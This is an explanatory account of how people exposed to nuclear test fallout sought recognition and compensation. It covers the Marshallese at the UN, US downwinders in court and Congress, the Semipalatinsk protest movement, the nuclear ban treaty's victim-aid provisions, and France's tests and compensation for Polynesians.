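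The United States has declassified over 10 million pages, including records of weapons tests and radiation experiments on people. Some are heavily redacted, and a 2022 American feasibility study estimated that at least 40 million to 80 million pages of unprocessed records still had to be reviewed. It estimated that declassifying further documents on the 67 Marshall Islands tests would cost $100 million to $200 million. The work could therefore cost about as much as the whole compensation fund, before adjusting for inflation. Agreements in force since May 2024 provide $10 million to improve access to documents, but only those the United States has already given the Marshall Islands.

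The country also has little independent evidence. In 2019 the World Health Organization found that the country lacked the staff and technical capacity to monitor radiation or its health effects. A national radiological study completed in 1995 reportedly analysed only 432 of about 1,200 islands in detail. The Marshallese get most of their information from the United States, whose Energy Department took over the nuclear work of the Atomic Energy Commission. The department still meets the Marshallese government every year, most recently for two and a half days in Honolulu, according to Nuclear News' *DOE meeting focuses on Marshall Islands' legacy activity* (2025).

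The dispute over Runit Island, at Enewetak, shows why this dependence matters. The United States put radioactive debris from the tests into a bomb crater there and covered it with a concrete dome. The crater has no lining, so groundwater that rises and falls with the tide touches the waste. The Energy Department maintains that leaks would hardly change radiation levels, because the lagoon already holds far more radioactivity than the dome. That may be correct, though it also implies that the lagoon is badly contaminated, and residents still have to rely largely on the department's word.

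The Marshallese also object to the department's radiation limit of 100 millirem a year, which is a general safety standard. The American Environmental Protection Agency uses a limit of 15 at certain contaminated sites, but explains that this applies only until a clean-up ends, after which the limit is 100 in the United States too. That leaves disagreement about whether the clean-up in the islands is complete, and the Marshallese government maintains that problems remain.

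Distrust now extends to outside researchers in general. The National Nuclear Commission, which the government set up in 2017 to pursue nuclear justice, has written an ethics protocol to stop outsiders from using the islands for their own ends. A descendant of survivors from Kiritimati, another Pacific island used for nuclear tests, similarly argued at a UN meeting in September 2026 that survivors should not merely be "sources of stories, information or data" and should have access to the findings (United Nations, 2026).

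### The turn to the Human Rights Council

The Marshall Islands joined the United Nations in 1991. American courts were closed to it and Congress had not acted, so it later turned to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva. On 7 October 2022 the Council adopted resolution 51/35 without a vote. The resolution asked the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) to help the National Nuclear Commission and to report on the obstacles to Marshallese human rights resulting from the tests.

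The UN Human Rights Council's *Technical assistance and capacity-building* (2022) mentions the American settlement and the petition before Congress in its introductory paragraphs. Its paragraphs on action declare that the Marshallese government is not responsible for the tests, but never mention the United States, which is. This wording probably helped to secure agreement.

The report that followed in 2024 was blunter. OHCHR staff had visited the islands three times and consulted survivors, Marshallese officials and the American government. OHCHR urged the United States to acknowledge its role fully, consider a formal apology, declassify records as far as possible and consider funding full reparation. It also proposed transitional justice, an approach countries often use after dictatorships or wars. This combines establishing the truth with accountability, reparation and measures to keep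 the harm from happening again.

When the Council discussed the report on 4 October 2024, fourteen states spoke and most supported further work. According to Just Security, the American delegation acknowledged the hardship but questioned the report's scientific and historical evidence. Six days later, the Council asked for more reports and widened the consultations to include Marshallese people living abroad.

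OHCHR presented the next report, A/HRC/63/76, on 1 October 2026. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a discussion that included the National Nuclear Commission. According to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026), the report found that the 1986 settlement did not cover harm to future generations, moral damage or environmental degradation. OHCHR again called for the release of records and suggested that the international community consider steps, through the Trusteeship Council, to acknowledge and apologise for the tests' effects on human rights. PINA's *Marshall Islands nuclear victims still seek justice 80 years after testing began* (2026) adds that the report called for remedies grounded in Marshallese culture and the communities' own priorities.

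The suggestion about the Trusteeship Council was new; in 2024 OHCHR had recommended an apology only from the United States. Global Voices' *Marshall Islands demands justice for US nuclear testing in the Pacific* (2024) reports that President Heine asked the General Assembly that September for an apology from the United Nations itself, and PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026) reports that she asked again two years later. Her requests very likely influenced the report. An apology may still be hard to obtain, because the Trusteeship Council has had no territory to supervise since 1994 and its members are now the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, which carried out the tests.

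### What a seat at the United Nations changed

In 1954 Dwight Heine went to the Trusteeship Council at American expense, as an adviser to the American delegation. The Marshallese government now sends its own delegations and can invite investigators. Gaviria Betancur's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the human rights of internally displaced persons* (2025) followed a UN expert's ten-day visit, at the government's invitation, to study displacement from the tests, disasters and climate change. The country also won a seat on the Human Rights Council for 2025 to 2027, so it has a vote in the body that considers its case.

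The Marshall Islands can now also choose its allies. In 1954 India and the Soviet Union took up the islanders' cause for their own reasons. On 7 October 2026 Samoa presented a new resolution on behalf of eight Pacific countries, including the Marshall Islands. PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the resolution by consensus and asked for continued technical help from OHCHR.

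Statehood has also let the Marshallese give their own account of the petitions. In a 2026 statement at the United Nations, the Marshall Islands recalled the leaders who had come to "these same halls" in 1954 and 1956, and argued that concern over Marshallese exposure eventually helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. This is plausible, although the Bravo test had also caused alarm about fallout well beyond the Pacific. If the claim is right, the petitions helped stop atmospheric testing by the treaty's members, but only after the tests in the Marshall Islands had ended.

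Independence has given the Marshallese little influence over the American government. The UN Human Rights Council can recommend reparations but cannot make Congress pay for them. The Marshall Islands also depends on American economic assistance, which the 2024 agreements extend to 2043. The United States may set any terms it likes for the museum and document grants included in that assistance.

In one respect the Marshallese are worse off than in 1954, when the United States had to answer their petition before the Trusteeship Council. The United States withdrew from the Human Rights Council in 2025. When the Marshallese delegation asked there on 1 October 2026 how there could be justice if those responsible insisted that "the matter is settled", no American delegate took part in the discussion.

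## People downwind inside the testing states

The Marshallese could not vote for the government that tested bombs on their islands, and its courts turned them away. Americans who lived near the Nevada test site could both vote and sue. They are known as downwinders, people living where wind carried radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Their political rights protected them less than might be expected. They eventually got more dependable compensation than the Marshallese, but neither their votes nor their lawsuits stopped a test. People in Kazakhstan had no free elections or independent courts for most of the testing period, yet they helped to close the Soviet site.

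### How the United States chose Nevada

The first Americans downwind of a nuclear test lived in New Mexico, where the Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. The Army warned nobody nearby and afterwards told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. Many families in the area drank rainwater that ran off their roofs, so they needed to know that fallout could contaminate it.

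After the war the United States moved its tests to the Pacific. Project Nutmeg, a secret 1949 study of possible sites at home, found merit in the coast of North Carolina, where the prevailing winds would carry fallout out to sea. The Atomic Energy Commission did not pursue a home site until the Korean War made testing in the Pacific seem slow and vulnerable. In December 1950 it chose part of a bombing range in Nevada, and President Truman approved. The government already controlled the land, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was fairly close, and few people lived downwind. Officials made the decision in secret, so the residents' elected representatives had no chance to debate it in public. The Commission announced the site on 11 January 1951, sixteen days before the first explosion.

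*Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987), the appeal judgment in the downwinders' main lawsuit, describes who controlled the tests. The president approved each series, and the Commission approved detailed plans for each explosion. An on-site test manager could postpone an explosion because of bad weather, and a radiological safety officer carried out the plans for protecting the public. Over a hundred bombs went off in the open air between 1951 and 1962.

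Officials preferred winds that blew east or north-east, to keep fallout away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles. If the tests had to take place in Nevada, this was a sensible way to expose fewer people, but it exposed the same people repeatedly, in ranching country and in small Utah towns such as St. George. Those residents could vote, but they were far outnumbered by people who gained from the policy or felt safer because of it. This is the weakness Anna Stilz sees in giving minorities only a vote. The testers also had reason to avoid delays. According to the minutes of a Commission meeting in February 1955, Commissioner Thomas Murray insisted that nothing must interfere with that year's test series.

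### What the neighbours were told

In a January 1951 handbill, the Commission announced that it would give no public notice of the time of any test and that it expected no danger outside the bombing range. In a 1957 booklet, it told residents, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out," and advised them not to be bothered by reports of Geiger counters "going crazy".

The Commission warned people after some explosions, but *Allen v. United States* (Jenkins, 1984), the trial judgment in the same case, describes warnings to stay indoors as sporadic and lasting only a couple of hours. This was partly because the operating rules often did not require special warnings until the expected dose at a place passed 10 roentgens of radiation, even though the government's limit for people outside the site was 3.9 roentgens a year. A town could therefore receive about two and a half times the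 annual limit without triggering a warning.

The worst fallout came in the spring of 1953. After a test called Harry that May, monitors decided against taking a number of milk samples "in order to avoid arousing public concern". Children absorb radioactive iodine mainly through milk. In 1962 a Public Health Service official calculated that milk produced near Cedar City, Utah, in May 1953 would have contained as much radioactive iodine as milk did after the 1957 reactor accident at Windscale in England. British officials monitored the milk around Windscale for nearly two months, while the whole off-site monitoring team in Nevada left within five days of the last explosion of the series.

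The residents could not easily check what the Commission told them, because nobody had taken the measurements they needed. Workers at the site wore badges that recorded their individual exposure, but the Commission gave badges to nearby residents on a wide scale only in 1957, and then only to some. Judge Bruce Jenkins observed that more direct data existed on radioactive strontium in the bones of people in Nepal than in the bones of people in St. George. The Marshallese had at least been examined by doctors, who did so partly for their own purposes.

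### *Allen v. United States*

Ranchers who lost more than 4,000 sheep in 1953 were the first to go to court. They had a right to sue, but the government controlled most of the evidence, and they lost the case in 1956 after government experts denied that fallout was to blame. In 1982 the judge from that case concluded that the government had deceived the court, and ordered a new trial. A higher court disagreed, and the new trial never took place.

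The larger case began in August 1979, when residents of Utah, Nevada and Arizona sued over cancers and leukaemia they blamed on the tests. The case eventually had 1,192 plaintiffs. Meanwhile, a federal task force was looking for a middle way between lawsuits and blanket compensation. According to the journalist Susan Stranaham, its members all agreed that fallout had very likely killed or sickened a few people and that the government ought to take responsibility for them. The White House disbanded the task force, and the case went to trial in September 1982.

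Lawyers for both sides picked 24 typical claims for the court to try first. Jenkins heard 98 witnesses over three months. In May 1984 he ruled that the government had been negligent in how it monitored fallout and what it told the public. He entered final judgment for the plaintiffs in nine claims and for the government in fourteen, and left one open, which may be why some accounts give the number of winners as ten. The fourteen claims failed mainly because the evidence did not link each plaintiff's illness to fallout strongly enough. Radiation leaves no mark that distinguishes the tumours it causes from others, and the poor monitoring made the link even harder to prove.

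The government appealed, and in April 1987 it won on a point unrelated to whether fallout had caused the cancers. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over a "discretionary function", meaning a matter on which officials have to use their judgment, even if they abuse it. Jenkins had confined the exclusion to high-level policy, such as the decision to test, and had held the government liable for how lower officials carried the policy out. Weeks after Jenkins ruled, the Supreme Court decided in a case about aircraft inspections that the exclusion depends on the nature of the decision, not the rank of the person making it.

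The appeal court therefore asked whether anyone at the test site had disobeyed a specific safety instruction, and found no proof that anyone had. Logan wrote that the plaintiffs' entire case rested on the fact that the government could have made better plans, and added, "This is probably correct, but it is insufficient." The rule has the perverse effect that a safety plan requiring less of officials gives them fewer instructions to break. There is still a serious argument for immunity. Officials had weighed public safety against what they saw as national necessity, and the court thought judges should not reopen that choice decades later.

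Judge Monroe McKay agreed in a separate opinion that the law required this result, but he complained that "the king can do no wrong" still held for all but the most trivial federal matters. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases* records, so even the nine winners got nothing.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

The appeal court had pointed out that Congress could still provide a remedy, and the downwinders' votes gave them influence there. Wayne Owens, who had been listed as one of the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Allen* and was by then a congressman from Utah, sponsored a compensation bill in the House of Representatives. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah pushed for compensation in the Senate. The Marshallese, whose own request to Congress is still unanswered, have never had members of Congress of their own to do this for them.

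In October 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, apologising on behalf of the nation and offering $50,000 to downwinders who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests and later developed one of a list of diseases. Claimants did not have to prove that fallout had made them ill, which most of the test plaintiffs in *Allen* had failed to do. The weakness of this approach is that eligibility depends on where Congress draws the lines, so a person could get $50,000 while a neighbour with the same cancer across the county boundary got nothing.

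Those boundaries did not follow the fallout very closely. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated how much radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests had reached people's thyroids in every county of the mainland United States. Four of the five counties with the highest average doses were in Idaho and the fifth was in Montana, and the Act covered neither state. New Mexicans who had lived near the Trinity test were not eligible either. In 2005 some of them founded the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium to campaign for inclusion.

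In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to renew and widen the Act, but Republican leaders in the House objected to the cost, and the House never voted on it. The Act lapsed that June. By then the government had paid more than $2.6 billion on some 40,000 claims, including those of uranium workers. Sick people could not file new claims for the next year. Congress revived the programme in the tax and spending law of 4 July 2025, after Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri pressed for a version that also covered radioactive waste in his state.

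| Group | Payment before the lapse | Payment under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| People who took part in tests on site | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People who lived near nuclear weapons waste in listed areas of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska | Nothing | $50,000, or medical costs if higher; $25,000 to surviving relatives |

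The 2025 law extended the downwinder area to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. New Mexicans can now claim if they lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and have a listed disease. They waited eighty years for this, although they voted for members of Congress throughout. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. The law also doubled the downwinders' payment from $50,000 to $100,000, but $50,000 in 1990 bought about as much as $120,000 did in 2025.

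The law left out Montana, Colorado, parts of Nevada and Arizona, and Guam, an American island territory that received fallout from the Pacific tests. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had recommended in 2005 that people who lived on Guam during those tests should qualify on similar terms to other downwinders. They are American citizens, but Guam has no senators, and its one delegate to the House cannot vote on the passage of laws. This may not fully explain why Guam was left out, since Montana has two senators and was left out too. Representation gave people a chance to bargain, but some waited decades before anyone bargained well for them. Missouri gained because a senator in the majority party made it a priority.

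### Payments to downwinders and to the Marshallese

The Marshallese Nuclear Claims Tribunal also used a list of diseases and did not make claimants prove the cause. Its awards for personal injury ranged from $12,500 to $125,000, depending on the illness. By the late 2000s it had awarded roughly $96 million to some 2,000 people. The average award, a little under $50,000, was close to the sum Congress had set for American downwinders, but awards for some illnesses were far higher.

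The larger difference was in whether claimants were paid in full. The Tribunal had paid only about three quarters of what it had awarded for injuries when its money ran down, and nobody was obliged to top up the Marshallese fund. The American programme also ran out of money, in 2000, and the Justice Department sent claimants letters promising to pay them later. Congress then voted the funds, and the claimants were paid.

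A different calculation is more favourable to the American government. The $600 million to $850 million it says it has spent on the Marshallese comes to between about $55,000 and $77,000 for each of the 11,000 people who lived in the islands in the mid-1950s, whether or not they fell ill. Much of that was not compensation, though, and the Marshallese also lost the use of whole atolls. The Tribunal awarded many times more for land and other property damage than for injuries, and the property awards went almost entirely unpaid. The American downwinders' scheme pays nothing for land.

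### The movement that helped close Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 on the steppe near Semipalatinsk, in what is now eastern Kazakhstan. *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum* (Karim, 2026) quotes Zhangeldy Syrymbet, a Kazakh diplomat, as saying that a total of 456 tests affected nearly 1.5 million people. The authorities told the villagers very little. In 1957 they opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk to study the effects of radiation on the villagers and disguised it as a centre for treating brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock.

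For forty years nobody could protest openly. Then in February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests and drifted over inhabited areas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, a candidate for the new Soviet parliament, was due to discuss his election campaign on Kazakh television. He used the time to reveal the leak and call a meeting. On 28 February some 5,000 people came to the Writers' Union in Alma-Ata, then the capital, and founded a movement. They named it Nevada-Semipalatinsk in solidarity with people living near the American test site in Nevada.

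The movement gathered more than a million signatures and held large rallies, and coal miners threatened to strike if the tests continued. The government cancelled 11 of the 18 explosions planned at the site for 1989. The last explosion there took place on 19 October that year. In August 1991 Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, closed the site by decree, 42 years to the day after the first explosion.

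The site would very probably have closed in the early 1990s even if Suleimenov had kept to the planned speech. The movement could not have existed without the reforms of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was himself unenthusiastic about testing. He had stopped all Soviet tests from August 1985 until early 1987, and resumed them when the United States would not stop too. Suleimenov was also an insider, the head of the official writers' union, and the regional Communist Party chief had separately asked Gorbachev to halt or reduce the tests. By the time Nazarbayev signed the decree, a failed coup in Moscow had left the central government too weak to resist.

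The timing still suggests that the protests mattered. Testing at Semipalatinsk stopped two years before Gorbachev declared a new moratorium in October 1991, and almost three years before the last American test, in September 1992. The Soviet Union exploded one more bomb in October 1990, at its Arctic site on the islands of Novaya Zemlya, so it was still willing to test, but no longer in Kazakhstan. The wider halt cannot explain that difference, and popular pressure is the best explanation. Protesters in Nevada had no comparable success, although they had been free to organise all along. Unlike the Soviet government in Kazakhstan, the American government was not losing control of Nevada, and many people there earned their living from the site.

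Stopping the tests did not bring much redress. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and a year later Kazakhstan passed its own law giving victims benefits and modest one-off payments, so people who had lived downwind helped fund their own compensation through their taxes.

### Help for victims under the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, spreads this cost in theory. Article 6 requires each member state to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who have been affected by nuclear use or testing, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion. Each state must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 calls on members that can help affected member states to do so, and makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting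 them.

The first duty thus falls on the state where the victims live, even if another state exploded the bombs. This helps victims, who need not wait for the responsible government to accept blame. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the responsibility it places on former testers does not currently bind the United States, Russia or France. Kazakhstan has joined, so it has a treaty duty to care for the people exposed by Soviet tests.

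The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They agreed by consensus on a political declaration and nine decisions, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026). One decision set up an international mechanism to help victims. *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes this mechanism as voluntary. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) lists a United Nations database to match offers of help with needs, and guidelines on assisting victims according to age and gender.

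The conference did not create the trust fund that Kazakhstan and many survivors wanted. It left the matter to a committee, although members had already been discussing draft terms. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and the governments with the most reason to pay are outside the treaty.

Survivors spoke after the governments, in a session of little more than an hour on victims and clean-up. *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (Kawasaki 2026), a Japanese campaigner's account of the third day, lists among the speakers an Aboriginal Australian affected by nuclear tests, a test victim from French Polynesia, and a youth group working on the Kazakh tests. Mary Dickson, an American downwinder, told a separate meeting that week that survivors' stories around the world share recurring themes, including "the burden placed on the victims to prove their suffering is real".

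## French nuclear tests, the neighbours who sued and the Polynesians who could not

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and its last in French Polynesia in January 1996. It carried out 210 tests in all, 17 in the desert and 193 in the Pacific, according to Buffet (2026), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a French Senate report on compensation. Fallout reached people under French rule and in other countries. Ghana and Nigeria opposed the tests through diplomacy, and Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. Only states can bring a case there, so the Polynesians, who were French citizens, could not sue.

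### Ghana, Nigeria and the Sahara tests

France planned its first nuclear tests during Algeria's war of independence. Ghana, independent since 1957, led the opposition. In July 1959 its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, wrote an open letter asking France to give up the tests, and claimed to speak for all Africans. That December an international protest team set out from Accra, Ghana's capital. The team aimed to stop the tests "or at least to embarrass the French government", according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *International team campaigns against nuclear testing in Africa (Sahara Protest) 1959-1960*. France carried out its first test on 13 February 1960.

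Nigeria was still a British colony, so its prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, took his protest to London instead of Paris. British scientists assured him that the tests would be safe, and Britain set up stations in Nigeria to monitor fallout. *Beyond the Cold War and decolonization* (Mayoux, 2026) recounts that when the stations detected debris from the first test, British officials told Balewa privately, and he resolved to give Nigerians "all the facts". He never did, probably because he had publicly accepted the British assurances. Few exposed populations have had fallout measured so promptly, but Nigerians did not learn the results because Balewa withheld them.

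*A-Tests in Sahara*, a newspaper report of February 1961, records that Ghana temporarily froze French assets after the second test. Nigeria went further after the third, on 27 December 1960, the first since Nigerian independence. Prime Minister Balewa gave the French ambassador and his staff 48 hours to leave and closed Nigerian ports and airports to French ships and planes. The timing of this protest, Nigeria's strongest, followed Balewa's political needs rather than the severity of the fallout. Early samples showed no marked rise in radioactivity this time, but Balewa was competing with Ghana's Nkrumah for influence in Africa, and he signed an unpopular defence pact with Britain on the day he expelled the ambassador.

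France exploded a fourth bomb in April 1961 and indicated that it would be the last above ground. African governments took this to mean that all testing in the Sahara would end, and Nigeria lifted its ban on French ships and planes, a ban that was also costing it port revenue. France then carried out 13 underground tests in the desert, the last in 1966. *The Nkrumah Factor*, a study of Nigerian and Ivorian diplomacy, notes that France and Nigeria resumed relations only in autumn 1965.

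The protests probably helped to end the above-ground tests in Africa. The Conversation's *France struggled to relinquish Algeria as a nuclear test site, archives reveal* reports that the fallout in Ghana and Nigeria surprised French officials, and that Algerian representatives also contested the most harmful French plans. But in July 1962 the French government chose two Polynesian atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa, as its next test site, and in 1966 it began exploding bombs in the open air there.

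Having their own government did not always ensure that people were heard, either. Algeria became independent in 1962, but its president, Ahmed Ben Bella, let the underground tests continue. French officials left out the controversy when they briefed the leaders of France's former African colonies. When Nigeria's health minister visited Chad, he was dismayed to find that people there sincerely believed the tests would benefit them.

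### Australia and New Zealand at the International Court of Justice

Australia and New Zealand sued France on 9 May 1973. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful and to order France to stop them. It argued that every state had a right to be free from such tests, that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas. New Zealand worded its claim more broadly, to cover any nuclear test that produced fallout.

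Neither Australia nor New Zealand wanted its case to depend on proving injury. The Trail smelter tribunal had required serious harm and clear evidence of it, and according to Quimbee's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, France called the fallout on Australia negligible.

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Australia relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes and, alternatively, on the two countries' general declarations accepting the Court's authority (International Court of Justice, 1974). France replied that the treaty was no longer in force and that its own declaration excluded matters of national defence, and it refused to appear.

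On 22 June 1973, the Court issued an interim order, by 8 votes to 6, that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory until the Court gave judgment. France began a new series on 21 July, while a cabinet minister watched from a New Zealand frigate outside French waters. In January 1974, France withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction for future cases.

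On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. The new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his ministers repeated this publicly over the following months.

These statements decided the case. In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), issued on 20 December, the majority reasoned in three steps:

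1. What Australia really wanted was an end to atmospheric tests.
2. A state that publicly declares what it will do, intending to be bound, takes on a legal obligation even if nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return, because other states are entitled to rely on it.
3. France had therefore bound itself to do what Australia wanted, and the Court had nothing left to decide.

The vote was 9 to 6, and the New Zealand judgment was essentially the same. The Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. Fiji had asked to join both cases, but the Court did not hear its concerns.

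Four of the dissenting judges objected that the majority had rewritten the claim, since Australia had asked the court to rule on the tests' legality as well as to end them. That criticism seems right, but a ruling might not have helped. *Word Made Law*, a law journal's comment on the judgments, suggests that an adverse decision "might well have been ignored". It adds that the judges might have looked to the Trail smelter case and found no convincing evidence of harm caused by France alone. The neighbours would then have won neither the case nor a binding promise from France.

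### How far the suit moved the tests underground

The suit was probably not the main reason France stopped testing in the open air. France disregarded the Court's interim order and completed two more series, in 1973 and 1974. When it announced the change in June 1974, it attributed it to the stage its weapons programme had reached. It exploded its first underground bomb in Polynesia in June 1975, so it must have begun preparing before the Court gave judgment.

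France also faced other pressure. Trade unions in Australia and New Zealand boycotted French ships and goods, protesters sailed into the test zone, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all given up atmospheric tests in 1963, which left France and China increasingly isolated. The lawsuit added to this pressure by keeping the tests in the news, and France's withdrawal from the Court's jurisdiction suggests that the case did it some harm.

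The judgment mattered more for the limit it placed on future tests. In 1961 France gave African governments an informal assurance about the Sahara, and five years later it resumed atmospheric testing in Polynesia. After 1974, resuming again would have broken a legal obligation, and France never did. It may not have wanted to, but Australia and New Zealand no longer had to rely on its wishes.

The Polynesians gained less. They were spared further atmospheric fallout, but France carried out another 147 tests beneath their atolls, and Buffet lists 42 leaks of radioactive gas. The interim order did not protect them either, because it covered only fallout on the territory of the two countries that had sued.

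### New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case

In June 1995, after a pause of about three years, President Jacques Chirac announced eight more underground tests. New Zealand could not bring a new case because France no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction. But the 1974 judgment allowed New Zealand to return to the Court if the basis of the judgment was "affected", and New Zealand did so in August.

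New Zealand argued that its original claim had covered contamination from any kind of test, and that newer evidence raised doubts about whether the atolls would hold the radioactive material. It also argued that a 1986 treaty protecting the South Pacific environment and customary law required France to carry out an environmental impact assessment, a study of the tests' likely effects, before testing. On this view France had to show that the tests would not contaminate the sea, whereas in 1973 the neighbours would have had to show that the tests harmed them. Australia and four Pacific island states, including the Marshall Islands, asked to join the case.

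The Court dismissed the request on 22 September 1995 by 12 votes to 3. The majority held that the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests, so underground tests could not affect its basis. The Court did not answer the argument about assessment. In 2010, in the dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, it held that international law requires an assessment if a project may do significant harm across a border.

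France had already exploded the first bomb of the new series by the time the Court ruled. Rioters in Tahiti had set fire to the airport, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *France Conducts Its First Nuclear Test* describes protests around the world. The protests may be why France stopped after six tests instead of eight.

### What the Polynesians were told

French Polynesia had about 125,000 inhabitants at the time of the atmospheric tests. They had an elected assembly and a seat in the French parliament, but like the downwinders of Utah they were a tiny minority of their country's voters. In 1964 a standing committee of the local assembly ceded Moruroa and Fangataufa to the French state free of charge, according to an amendment that left-wing deputies later put to the French National Assembly.

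Fallout from France's first Pacific test, on 2 July 1966, reached the Gambier Islands about eleven hours later. Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, found that the authorities evacuated a visiting French minister before the cloud arrived but did not warn the islanders. Rain then carried fallout into the cisterns many households drank from. Officials sent to measure the contamination suggested that it might be necessary to play down the true doses to keep the islanders' trust.

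The authorities had stocks of iodine, which helps protect the thyroid, from 1966, but withheld it from civilians for fear of arousing distrust. Buffet attributes such decisions partly to the limited knowledge of the time and partly to a wish to avoid opposition or panic.

The test that affected the most people, called Centaure, was part of the final atmospheric series. France exploded the bomb on 17 July 1974, a year after the interim order and a month after the announcement that such tests would end. The cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the predicted 8,500, and the wind carried it west to Tahiti, the most populated island, in two days. The army knew of the danger, but nobody told the inhabitants to take shelter.

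### Reconstructing the doses

French compensation later came to depend on a dose of one millisievert (mSv) in a year, the legal limit for the public's exposure to nuclear activities. The French atomic energy commission (CEA), whose military division had developed the bombs, produced the official dose estimates in 2005 and 2006. By those estimates, about 11,000 Polynesians had passed the threshold.

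Philippe and colleagues checked this work against documents France declassified in 2013. They reviewed six of the 41 atmospheric tests. (Buffet counts 46, probably because that total includes five safety trials.) They compared the original measurements with the numbers the CEA had used, and ran an American weather model to trace the clouds over islands where nobody had taken measurements.

For Centaure they found two apparent errors. The CEA had counted the fallout at Tahiti's monitoring station on one day only, leaving out what fell later, which made the total about a quarter too low. It had also assumed that the area around Papeete, the capital, received 0.13 times as much fallout as the station, although the original 1974 map gave a range up to 0.3. The official copy of the map showed a maximum of 0.2. Together these choices could have made some components of the dose more than three times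 too low. The revised totals for Papeete, in mSv, were as follows:

| Age group | CEA estimate | Revised estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 1 to 2 | 1.19 | 2.03 | 2.20 |
| Children aged 7 to 12 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Adults | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

For the Gambier Islands, the largest correction concerned drinking water. The CEA's highest estimate assumed that people drank from the village stream, but rainwater in household cisterns could have been about 20 times more radioactive. This and other corrections raised the estimated maximum total dose by a factor of about two and a half.

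Philippe and colleagues added up the islands and estimated that some 110,000 people, about 90 per cent of the population, could have received more than 1 mSv in a year. The word "could" matters because the revised figure for an adult in Papeete is still just under that threshold, and only the upper bound exceeds it. That bound accounts only for error in a single measurement, so the sounder conclusion is that nobody can tell which adults in Papeete passed 1 mSv. According to Buffet, France's nuclear safety authority has since said much the same.

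The experts commissioned by the International Atomic Energy Agency to review the 2006 estimates assumed that all the French data and calculations were correct, yet officials defended the estimates by saying that these experts had validated them. After Philippe and colleagues published, the CEA stood by its work in a booklet. In July 2021 President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged in Tahiti that France owed French Polynesia a "debt", but did not apologise.

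Higher doses do not necessarily mean many more cancers. Buffet cites a 2023 French medical study that compared 395 thyroid cancer patients with 555 other people and found no clear link between the disease and the tests. The study estimated that fallout might account for 0.6 to 7.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people who lived in French Polynesia during the tests, though by its own account inconsistent results made the findings hard to interpret.

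### Compensation since 2010

Polynesian politicians called on France to account for its nuclear tests well before the French government did so. *Commission d'enquête sur les conséquences des essais nucléaires aériens* (2006) presents an inquiry by the Assemblée de Polynésie française, the local assembly, whose findings went before a conference at the French parliament in February 2006. France passed a compensation law in January 2010.

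The law presumed that the tests had caused a claimant's illness if they had a listed disease and had been in a listed area at the relevant time. But the committee that decided claims could refuse one if it judged the risk from the tests "negligible", and it nearly always did. Up to 2017 it accepted 31 of 1,216 claims.

Parliament abolished the exception in 2017, and five of the committee's eight members resigned. The following year the committee introduced the 1 mSv threshold on its own initiative. Parliament then wrote it into law, with the support of a senator from French Polynesia. The acceptance rate rose to 44 per cent between 2018 and 2024, with an average payment of about €72,000. Under the threshold, the committee could still pay one islander and turn down a neighbour with the same illness, based on a calculation neither could check. That calculation used estimates from the body that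 had helped to carry out the tests.

Few Polynesians filed claims. Philippe and colleagues count 285 from residents in the law's first ten years, whereas the local health insurance fund has identified between 13,000 and 15,000 people with a listed disease since 1985. The tests probably didn't cause most of these illnesses, but the law was supposed to spare people from having to prove that they did. A commission meant to review the effects of the tests twice a year did not meet between February 2021 and April 2025, according to a deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale.

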